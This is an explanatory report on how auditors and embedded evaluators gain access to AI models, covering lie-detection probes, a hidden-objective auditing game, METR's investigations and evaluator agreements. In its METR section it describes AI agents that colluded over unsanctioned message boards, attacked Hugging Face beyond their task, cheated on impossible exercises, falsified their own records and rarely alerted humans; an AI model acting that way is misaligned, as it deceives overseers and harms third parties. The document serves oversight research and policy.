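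An auditor can measure how differently a model treats two groups from its answers, without access to its weights. Suppose an auditor sends applications from two groups to a hiring system that accepts about half of each. With 770 applications from each group, the auditor can estimate the gap in acceptance rates to within about 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence. Getting within 1 point takes about 19,000 from each. The auditor needs permission to send that many applications.

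Access mattered much more in a test of whether auditors could catch a dishonest company. For example, an auditor might ask how a bank's model would treat one applicant and receive its answer for another. The researchers built 1,500 simple models and chose each substitute to be as close as possible to the real case while reversing the answer. The probe had to detect whether the reported response was genuine.

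They evaluated the probes by AUROC, the probability that a probe gives a randomly chosen manipulated response a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

Probes given only the yes-or-no answer scored about 0.50, regardless of their size or the number of questions used. Adding the raw score behind the answer raised this by 0.08 on average. Adding the model's last internal layer raised it by another 0.06, the middle layer by almost nothing, and the first layer by 0.05. The resulting average of about 0.69 is better than guessing but far from reliable. The first layer probably helped because it is closest to the input and retains traces of which applicant the model was actually evaluating.

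A real auditor might also catch some substitutions by sending the same questions through the public product and comparing the answers, but this is impossible if the company has not released the model. A company could fake a model's internals too, but Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing a single answer, since the auditor can check whether many layers are consistent with one another.

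### Detecting lies in language models

The last task used four open-weight language models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. Each model judged whether statements were true or false, sometimes under instructions to deceive the user. The probe was given the question and the reply, but not the instructions, and had to identify the lies. The table gives the probe's average AUROC across the models. The figure for 100 transcripts without internal access is derived from the researchers' statement that the extra transcripts raised AUROC by about 0.17.

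| | 100 transcripts | 3,000 transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| No internal layers | About 0.73 | 0.90 |
| One internal layer | 0.92 | 0.98 |

An auditor with limited access to the model's internals and 100 examples did slightly better than one with 30 times as many examples and no internal access. Almost all the benefit came from the layer closest to the output. Each further layer added 0.01 or less, and a probe 25 times as large added at most 0.035. For this task, a company could have given auditors most of what they needed by revealing only that layer.

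Results for individual models differed from the average. Probes given only the text of the reply scored 0.91 on Google's Gemma but 0.78 on Mistral, which was also the only model for which more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. An access rule that suited one model might require too much or too little for another.

The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and all the transcripts, the average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In one of the new situations, a model pretended not to know the answer when the user said they meant harm. In another, it chose a different answer from its usual one, and the probes for two of the models did no better than guessing. More training examples usually made performance on new kinds of lies slightly worse, and in some cases so did more access. Goyal and colleagues suggest that the probes had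 learned features of the lies in their training set rather than of lying in general.

Suppose one reply in 100 is a lie, and an auditor checks 10,000 replies with a lie detector set to have the same error rate on lies and honest replies. If the suspicion scores for lies and honest replies follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.98 would catch about 93 of the 100 lies and wrongly flag about 725 honest replies. One with an AUROC of 0.67 would catch about 62 lies and wrongly flag about 3,700 honest replies. An official who heard only the 0.98 figure would greatly overestimate what auditors could find in practice, where nobody knows in advance what kinds of lie a model might tell.

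The experiments have other limits. The first two tasks used tiny models with five inputs, and the language models were smaller and older than the best ones of late 2026. Some published charts show the best of 64 runs, which an auditor with one attempt should not expect to match. A better-designed probe, however, might do more with the same access. The results are better evidence that the value of access varies by task than of how well a real audit would perform.

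### Finding a hidden objective

People may use access more flexibly than a small probe can. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Goyal and colleagues cite this "auditing game" as direct evidence about access.

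The game was realistic in one important way, because the teams did not know what they were looking for. But only one team lacked deeper access, and it might have been unlucky or less skilled. That team had neither the weights nor the training data, so the comparison cannot show which of them made the difference. The distinction matters in negotiations because a company might let evaluators search its training data on its own premises but not give them the weights, or the reverse.

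The advantage was smaller in a comparison cited by Goyal and colleagues, where lie detectors that used a model's internals only weakly outperformed those that did not. Access seems to help most when the model's ordinary replies give little evidence of what researchers are looking for, such as a substituted response or a concealed objective.

### What outsiders can tell an official

Outside experts can answer many questions about released products. They can measure whether a hiring tool favours one group, if they can send it enough applications. They can prove that a model's safeguards fail by getting past them, although a failed attempt proves less, as with ciphers. Open-weight models let them study how training methods affect behaviour, with full access and freedom to publish. They can also find loopholes in a proposed rule, as Larsen and colleagues did with the letter Z, because the argument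 depends on what perplexity means rather than on any company's data.

External researchers cannot tell from public models whether an unreleased model is dangerous, how a company supervises the models it uses internally, or whether AI is now doing much of the company's research. They also cannot establish that the company reported its test results honestly. The simulated audits suggest that asking the public models more questions would not always help.

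Outsiders can answer some questions by studying open-weight models, but they don't know whether the answers apply to closed models. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov used open-weight models to examine Pachocki's proposed limit on perplexity. Among models of equal perplexity, capability still rose about 52% as fast as it did among the best open-weight models overall, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If closed models behave the same way, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of AI progress. Ivanov is unsure that they do, especially if a cap pushed companies to put more effort into the later stages of training. An official could show the estimate to OpenAI and Anthropic and ask them to repeat the calculation on their own models, since they already have the loss figures and capability scores.

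## Investigations by invitation: METR's work at OpenAI and Anthropic

A company can let outside experts answer questions about its unreleased models by inviting a few in, agreeing with them on what they will examine, and showing them unpublished data. METR published three such investigations in 2026.

For the first investigation, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models, read the models' reasoning and review unpublished evidence. The resulting *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May, covered the risk that AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, might deliberately cause harm inside the companies that built them. Each company received a private report. According to METR, the companies could decide which unpublished evidence appeared in the public version but otherwise had no editorial control.

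One finding was that agents given hard tasks often broke rules and acted deceptively. Two months later, agents at OpenAI did both on a scale that led to a second investigation.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking exercises found a way to communicate with each other, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined an attack on the model-hosting company Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the software that graded their exercises worked.

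On 29 July OpenAI agreed to let Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR investigate, along with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, who worked under contract to METR. The terms appear in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), published on 26 August.

The agreement's seven questions covered which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did, what reasons they gave, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the exercises had encouraged the misbehaviour. METR had suggested close equivalents of the first six in a post dated 28 July, and OpenAI added the seventh. OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, 26 June to 13 July.

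The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits. They spoke to nine researchers in some depth. They also analysed about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning, and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had posted on a shared message board. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, but they could ask for more data. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

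OpenAI let METR describe the scope and general terms of the work. OpenAI could redact any other non-public information, and it limited the public report to thirty word-for-word quotations from the agents' reasoning. METR's private report to OpenAI quoted more than 100 passages, so METR paraphrased some of the others in the public version. METR could also tell readers whether the cuts mattered, and it stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted in the text. Readers of the declassified 2002 estimate on Iraq were not told that a dissent was missing.

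### Two extra visits

OpenAI had planned a single visit of about two days. It invited the investigators back twice after they wrote in their drafts that the data was incomplete.

| Visit | Transcripts available | What the investigators could say |
|---|---|---|
| 29–31 July | About 80, then about 280 | No confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | About 285 | The transcripts seemed to cover a minority of the attack |
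| 15–16 August | About 1,300 | The transcripts covered just over 90% of activity on the main message board |

During the second visit, the investigators tested how much they were missing by drawing 100 random messages from the message board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack, and the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages and estimated that the transcripts, which it had picked by searching for signs of the break-in, held roughly 30% of the activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied every transcript that matched a basic search for the message board, and the investigators found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages.

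With the larger set, the investigators found on their third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own records, which an earlier search for deception had missed. At least 96 transcripts contained false entries, all of which appeared to be small tests. The investigators had also improved their searches by then, so the extra data may not fully explain the discovery.

METR had no right to insist on the data. On 3 August it proposed a broader set of data, but OpenAI chose to continue with what the investigators already had because the full set would take substantial time to assemble. OpenAI agreed to most of a revised proposal 11 days later. METR's main leverage was probably that it could publish the limitation.

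### What the investigation covered and left out

OpenAI published its own account on the same day, informed partly by the investigation, so some of the facts might have come out anyway. But the public would have had to rely on OpenAI alone for them. Hugging Face could see from its own systems what the attackers had done, but it couldn't see the agents' reasoning.

METR found that about 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale. Many agents had exercises that turned out to be impossible, and they began looking for ways to cheat. They often recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. A search of all the transcripts found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a human, but none did.

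These findings can help officials decide whether safety rules should apply to models that a company uses only for research. A rule covering only released products would have missed most of the agents in the attack.

The agreed dates excluded other important events. OpenAI had disclosed at a security conference that its agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and had continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after 13 July, but the investigators could not examine either. They also could not investigate whether the agents had attacked other targets, how training had produced the behaviour, or whether OpenAI's safeguards and planned repairs were adequate.

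The investigators also could not query the main model. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. This ruled out the most informative kind of experiment, which is to change one condition and run the model again. For example, the investigators could read that agents with impossible tasks had looked for ways to cheat, but could not test whether the same agents would have behaved well if every task had been possible.

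### Was it independent?

Critics thought three people and six days were far too little for an incident in which AI agents had gained administrator access to some of a leading company's systems. Some did not consider the investigation independent, because OpenAI could cut the text and would decide whom to invite next time. When an airliner crashes in the United States, by contrast, a government agency decides what to examine and publishes its own findings. Others argued that METR should have withdrawn once it was clear that the message boards predated the period it could study.

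METR concedes part of this, writing that it was aware it might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of its judgement calls about drafting, editing and redactions. It stands by its conclusions, and argues that OpenAI set an excellent precedent by admitting researchers while its own inquiry was still going on, answering their questions and sharing more data when they asked.

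The extra data is the best evidence in METR's favour. A company that wanted only a favourable headline would have little reason to help outsiders prove that its first selection of transcripts was incomplete. But the agreed questions and dates did not change, so the investigators got much fuller answers to the questions OpenAI had accepted and none to the others. If they had withdrawn, the public would have had only OpenAI's account.

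Another objection is that the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read most of the transcripts. They did so because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process. At two million tokens each, or about 1.5 million words, 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 65 years to read full time.

METR found that the analysing model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under an innocent description, and the analysing model did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but was not confident that it would have noticed if the model had. A rival company's model might have been a useful check, although OpenAI could reasonably have hesitated to share its agents' reasoning with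 a competitor's model.

### How much AI speeds up Anthropic's research

In the third investigation, METR studied how far AI is accelerating the development of better AI, a question that outsiders cannot answer from public models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal records of test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR again took no payment but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly for data analysis.

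*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR saw Anthropic's test scores for its unreleased models but did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's systems. Anthropic redacted much more than OpenAI did, taking out most of METR's best evidence. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and noted that some of the redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

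METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Scores on Anthropic's version of a general capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since then (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), and other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to such tests than other companies do. It also said it would not be surprised if the true figure for Anthropic were closer to 1.3 or 3.

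Access to unreleased models seems to have changed the answer to whether AI progress has accelerated. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that someone looking only at released models could argue that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The unreleased models' scores make this hard to maintain. He quotes the AI policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who also thinks the acceleration is visible only if the internal models are counted.

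According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, so they seem to have changed their minds after seeing the private data. Mowshowitz was not surprised, because the companies had been saying much the same in public, and six weeks earlier Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. METR learned, in part, that the companies' public claims, which it could have discounted as self-interested, were roughly right.

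METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and called this judgement substantially uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, put AI's share below half. He argued that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has a strong incentive to give them more computing power to test their ideas, which also speeds up progress. In his model, the rate of progress is proportional to (research labour)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45. Doubling both doubles the rate, while doubling labour alone raises it by 46%.

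METR might reply that if Anthropic added computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, AI still caused the increase indirectly. The disagreement matters for policy because Tadepalli's explanation supports rules that limit computing power for research. An official choosing between rules would want to know how much the computing power of Anthropic's researchers had grown, which the company's records would show.

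### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

METR could also compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In the risk report it published in August, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR read and which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

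The difference of 0.03 matters mainly because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a doubling of the rate of progress. The company reaches this threshold, which it calls "dramatically accelerated progress", when its models improve twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research and AI is a plausible cause. An official who read only the public report could have thought the threshold was some way off.

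Anthropic told investors in early November that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought it had already done so. She had helped to investigate OpenAI but had not worked on the Anthropic assessment or seen the unredacted text, so she relied on public information. METR was more cautious. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold.

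METR had been harsher in May, when it found that the same section of Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). The report relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence because of its small sample, its coarse questions and the way it framed them. Three months later Anthropic gave METR much deeper access. This is one example against the fear that a company will shut out any evaluator that criticises it, though Anthropic may be unusual.

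### Public debate and policy

The *Frontier Risk Report* is the hardest of the three investigations to connect with any decision. Its warning about agents on hard tasks was public in May, and OpenAI also had a private report, but the attack on Hugging Face still happened.

The effect of the Hugging Face investigation is hard to separate from that of the attack, which OpenAI had disclosed before the investigators arrived and which would have worried officials anyway. The investigation may have made it easier for OpenAI to accept the embedded evaluators who started work there in November, since it had shown that outsiders could read sensitive transcripts on OpenAI's premises and still agree on a public text. But a regulator would have learned nothing from METR about whether OpenAI had fixed the problem, because OpenAI had excluded that question.

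The Anthropic assessment affected debate among specialists. Within a week, Tom Davidson, who studies how AI might speed up its own development, wrote that he now expected AI to take over AI research sooner. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) thought the findings ruled out the strongest form of an argument he had heard from economists, that more research labour would achieve little without more computing power. He changed his mind less about whether progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence, because a shortage of computing power could still slow it later.

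Lorica thought the assessment made it more urgent to decide what a law should count as AI-driven self-improvement. Mowshowitz backed the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena Anthropic so that legislators could read the full text and find out what else the company knew.

Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, wrote to Anthropic on 27 November to ask why it had redacted the assessment. Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied a week later. In *METR’s Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) said that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but would not give the committee the unredacted text or the missing information, because it was commercially sensitive and could help other developers move faster. White accepted that this "makes it hard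 for others to verify METR's work" and said that Anthropic was still weighing the trade-off.

The letter also mentions that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had just proposed a legal speed limit on AI that improves itself. METR's findings support such a limit, but they may not have prompted it. In September, while METR was still at work, Amodei had already called for companies to slow down, and he had access to everything METR saw and more.

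By early December, the assessment had led legislators to ask new questions but had not yet affected their decisions. Byrne's committee can cite METR's conclusion and Anthropic's agreement with it. That agreement would be more convincing if the finding were plainly unwelcome to Anthropic, but the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, and news that its research is accelerating may attract investors as well as alarm regulators.

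## Embedded evaluators: the terms of access

METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI, kept to seven agreed questions and had to request any data. Embedded evaluators stay at a company for weeks or months, use some of its internal systems and may talk to the people who build its models. They may notice a problem while a model is being trained, whereas investigators usually arrive after something has gone wrong.

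Embedded evaluators also have far more time. If the six people from Apollo Research who are joining OpenAI work full time for four months, they will have about 500 working days between them. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had at most 18.

### The September pledges

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to giving a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that they would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess both the finished models and how it trained them. Anthropic already published hundreds of pages about its models' risks, but Amodei conceded that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

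Amodei cited the precedent of supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison makes his plan look stronger than it is, because bank supervisors answer to a government agency with legal power over the bank, and the bank does not choose them. METR, the evaluator he named, could see only what Anthropic agreed to show it. In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing to make embedded evaluators part of AI legislation.

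Sam Altman promised employee-like access at OpenAI on the day Amodei's first essay came out. Both companies also made promises about publication. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI agreed days later that they should have "editorial independence".

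This would have been a large change for OpenAI. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI let METR read the model's raw reasoning, but its communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

### What the evaluators wanted

Six days after the pledges, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. They set five conditions:

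- Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI companies should not own them, do other significant business with them, or pay them according to what they find.
- Each company should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them say where they disagree with one another or with the company's staff.
- Evaluators should be able to publish their methods, findings and terms, and speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect intellectual property, customers, privacy, security or public safety.
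- Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, for instance by suing them, and evaluators should be confident of keeping their funding.
- Access should match that of the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff.

The signatories asked for full editorial control but accepted redactions to protect intellectual property. The companies could use that exception to argue for many redactions, because much of what an evaluator sees inside an AI company is intellectual property.

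Apollo Research made the technical case for embedding evaluators on 29 September. Evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release, but the worst risks may arise earlier, while the company is using the model internally. A model might run copies of itself outside the company's control or tamper with its successor's training. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of the model and how staff respond to its alarms. No test of the model alone can reveal these. A model may also recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would.

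The next day Apollo Research published its principles. It proposed that evaluators try to verify or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer, and report the results publicly. This borrows from auditing in other industries, and it makes a vague assurance harder to give, since the developer has to state something that could turn out to be false. Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) sets out four claims that it thinks a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning a model's attempts to undermine the methods its developer uses to align and control it:

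| Claim | Evidence an evaluator would need |
|---|---|
| Training did not reward subversion | Training tasks, rewards and transcripts |
| Strong tests find no tendency towards subversion | The model itself, and time to design tests |
| The model never attempted subversion in internal use | Records of internal use |
| Reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable | Raw reasoning and the monitoring systems |

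The right-hand column illustrates what each claim involves. An outsider with only the finished model could examine the claim about tests, but would have to take the developer's word for most of the others. The claims also depend on one another. If monitors caught only half of all attempts, a model that had made three would still have a one-in-eight chance of a clean record.

### The dispute over publication

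By October the companies and the evaluators were negotiating over what the September promises meant. Two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because findings might reveal trade secrets. The companies also worried that evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. One of the sources said the measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

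These worries are reasonable, because someone who spends four months reading training records will learn things a competitor would like to know and will still know them after leaving. But the proposed measures have drawbacks. Employees are less likely to speak frankly about a safety problem while a colleague takes notes. If the bar on working at two companies applied to whole organisations, it would rule out METR, which now has agreements with both. An organisation that has seen inside two companies can also tell whether one has unusually weak safeguards, which neither company's own staff could easily do.

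OpenAI later settled on milder rules for this problem. Its protocols in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include conflict disclosures and "cool off periods."

Another person, who knew of past dealings with the companies, told Reuters that information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property, which leads to arguments and redactions. Anthropic, for example, considers information about computing power and training commercially sensitive. But figures on computing power could help settle METR's disagreement with Tadepalli over what caused Anthropic's acceleration, and the answer bears on what kind of rule an official should choose.

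The forum's time limit on redactions would help with some of this. A figure that is valuable to a rival in November may be worth little a year later, when the company has moved on to other models. Releasing it then is useful to historians and to officials who review a rule, but less useful to the officials who have to write the rule in the meantime.

### What the companies agreed to

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR on 15 October, two days after the Reuters report. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can still require redactions of certain sensitive findings. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that they can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and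 that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis.

OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that analyses what happens inside them. Of the two companies' arrangements, the table compares the four that are most likely to produce an independent public assessment.

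| | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duration and staff | Four months, six people | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves each person | First phase covers one training run | Ongoing since October, six people |
| Scope | Whether models covertly work against OpenAI, and whether anyone would notice | Quality of OpenAI's own tests for deception and similar behaviour | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Risk assessments of models and safety practices |
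| Systems seen | Selected models, including unreleased ones; training data; monitoring systems | A few models, at least one of them internal-only; raw reasoning; selected tests and transcripts | Versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Internal tools and systems, nearly on a par with Anthropic's risk team |
| Access to employees | Pre-approved staff; others through OpenAI | None listed in its terms | Under OpenAI's general protocol | About 15 interviews for the November assessment |
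| Payment | Apollo generally asks for market rates | None; OpenAI covers computing costs | None | None |
| Redaction | OpenAI may request cuts to confidential information | OpenAI may request cuts to non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Under OpenAI's publication protocol | Anthropic may cut non-public information |
| Right to describe limits | Yes | Yes | Part of METR's standard approach | Yes |

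The entries on payment for Apollo and METR reflect their general policies. METR accepts no payment for any of its risk assessments, as its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* confirms. Apollo thinks evaluators deserve fair pay, but its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out work where payment depends on the outcome. Both policies are compatible with the forum's conditions.

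According to OpenAI's announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, METR can set its own priorities within the chosen training run and change its searches and experiments as it learns more. This is a clear advance on the fixed questions of August, but OpenAI still limited the scope of the investigation by choosing the run.

Goodfire's work is harder to count as outside scrutiny. Its researchers will help OpenAI monitor and debug training, and they will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire also plans to publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thought this looked much like contract work. He also cited a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but an official would learn more from an evaluator that writes for the public.

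Anthropic also has an agreement with the consulting company Accenture, whose specialist AI business, Faculty, will test models and their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years, so the effort could grow much larger than METR's team of six. Accenture's independence is more doubtful. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. Accenture makes money by helping businesses and governments use AI, so a finding that scared customers away could hurt Accenture too. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has yet settled how to fund independent evaluation.

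It is also working with the biosecurity group SecureBio and is in early talks with Hugging Face, EconoTimes reports. In the same report, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### How far the terms fall short of the pledges

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Jacob Steinhardt, Transluce's chief executive, had signed the forum's letter in a personal capacity, so the terms he accepted in November fell short of what he had called the minimum in September. Transluce treats the pilot as a first step. Both organizations intend to follow it with a broader assessment in early 2027, though the details are not final.

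The most serious restriction on Transluce is that it may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, though its staff will have access to at least one. Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model of this kind. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but not the public. The committee will receive the full, unredacted findings and hear disputes about access, which meets the forum's demand for a direct line to the board. A committee with authority inside OpenAI may be able to fix a problem faster than a regulator could, but reporting to it does not help legislators decide whether internal models need regulation.

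The grounds for redaction are also wide. The forum would allow redaction to protect a short list of interests, while OpenAI may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property "and other non-public information". Anthropic's right to redact METR's November assessment was just as wide. Evaluators are embedded to see non-public information, so almost anything they discover could qualify. Apollo negotiated a safeguard that bars OpenAI from asking for a cut simply because a finding is unfavourable. But an unfavourable finding will usually rest on confidential evidence, so OpenAI could often give a legitimate reason for removing that evidence, whatever its real motive.

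Heavy redaction doesn't break Amodei's promise if the promise covers only "key findings". METR published its conclusions about Anthropic freely, but redactions removed most of its best evidence. The text was still much better than one that needed approval from a company's communications staff. Readers who hoped that "without editorial control" would also apply to the evidence had reason to be disappointed.

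Critics of OpenAI's pilots also objected to the rules on talking to staff. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI pre-approves the employees Apollo may have substantive conversations with. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before going further if anyone else approaches them. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

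Von Arx argued that employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can ask for a document only after learning it exists, and may learn of it from a passing remark or a discussion between engineers. An employee worried about a safety problem is also less likely to raise it with Apollo if OpenAI will know about the conversation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three recently dismissed OpenAI safety researchers, had already urged the company in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to keep Altman's promise.

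OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. It told NPR that evaluators can ask to speak to employees who are not on the approved list and can get official statements about things they learn informally. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving "deep access" to some of its most sensitive tools and models. She may well be right about the models, but the critics' complaint was mainly about access to people and messages.

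The official statements matter because Apollo may not publish what it learns from conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo could publish this if it found the gap in the system's records or if OpenAI confirmed it. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how this limited its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from gossip and honest mistakes, but it lets the company keep a true and damaging remark out of the report if no record survives.

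### Why officials need to know the limits

Apollo Research calls its right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot. This right can determine how much an evaluator's findings are worth to someone who has not seen the evidence.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has secretly worked against its developer, and that if so, it made five attempts. Embedded evaluators, who would recognise any attempt they read about, then report that they found none. How much their report should reassure the official depends on which records they saw.

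| Records the evaluators read | Chance of missing all five attempts | Official's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| A random 90% | 0.001% | Almost zero |
| A random 30% | 17% | 7% |
| 30% chosen by the company to exclude any attempts | 100% | 30% |

The evaluators could write exactly the same conclusion in each case. An official who does not know how they got their records cannot choose between an estimate of almost zero and one of 30%. Gaps of this size do occur. For example, METR's initial transcripts from the Hugging Face attack covered roughly 30% of the activity.

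A statement of limits also makes refusals visible. Transluce will report what further access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. Officials will then know that something is missing, which is a condition of Milgrom's argument about silence. A refusal may have an innocent explanation, such as security, but officials can ask for that explanation. OpenAI also has some reason to agree to requests, because it knows that each refusal may be published. The same pressure probably helped METR get its extra transcripts in August.

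METR could tell readers whether a cut Anthropic had made to the evidence removed the support for a conclusion or changed nothing. METR also wrote in its November assessment that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert with the same evidence might have reached a different conclusion. An official relying on the assessment is therefore relying on METR's judgement as well as Anthropic's data, and might want a second evaluator to look at the same material.

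Evaluators can describe only the limits on their access that they know about. If Apollo never hears of a relevant system because the engineer who runs it is not on the approved list, Apollo will not ask to see it, and its report will not mention a refusal. Even a gap that evaluators know about may remain, as Liam Byrne's committee found when Anthropic refused to supply the evidence missing from METR's assessment.

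## Access through governments and law

Embedded evaluators see what a company has agreed to show them. Governments can get private capability information by setting up their own bodies to test AI models, or by passing laws that make companies disclose information or admit auditors. Outside experts benefit only if this information reaches people other than the officials who receive it.

### Government testers

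Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in 2023 and later renamed it the AI Security Institute. Its staff test leading models and advise ministers, but they do not license models or enforce rules. They get models by agreement with the companies, so this route also depends on consent. However, a company may be more willing to trust a government with an unreleased model than to trust a small non-profit with one.

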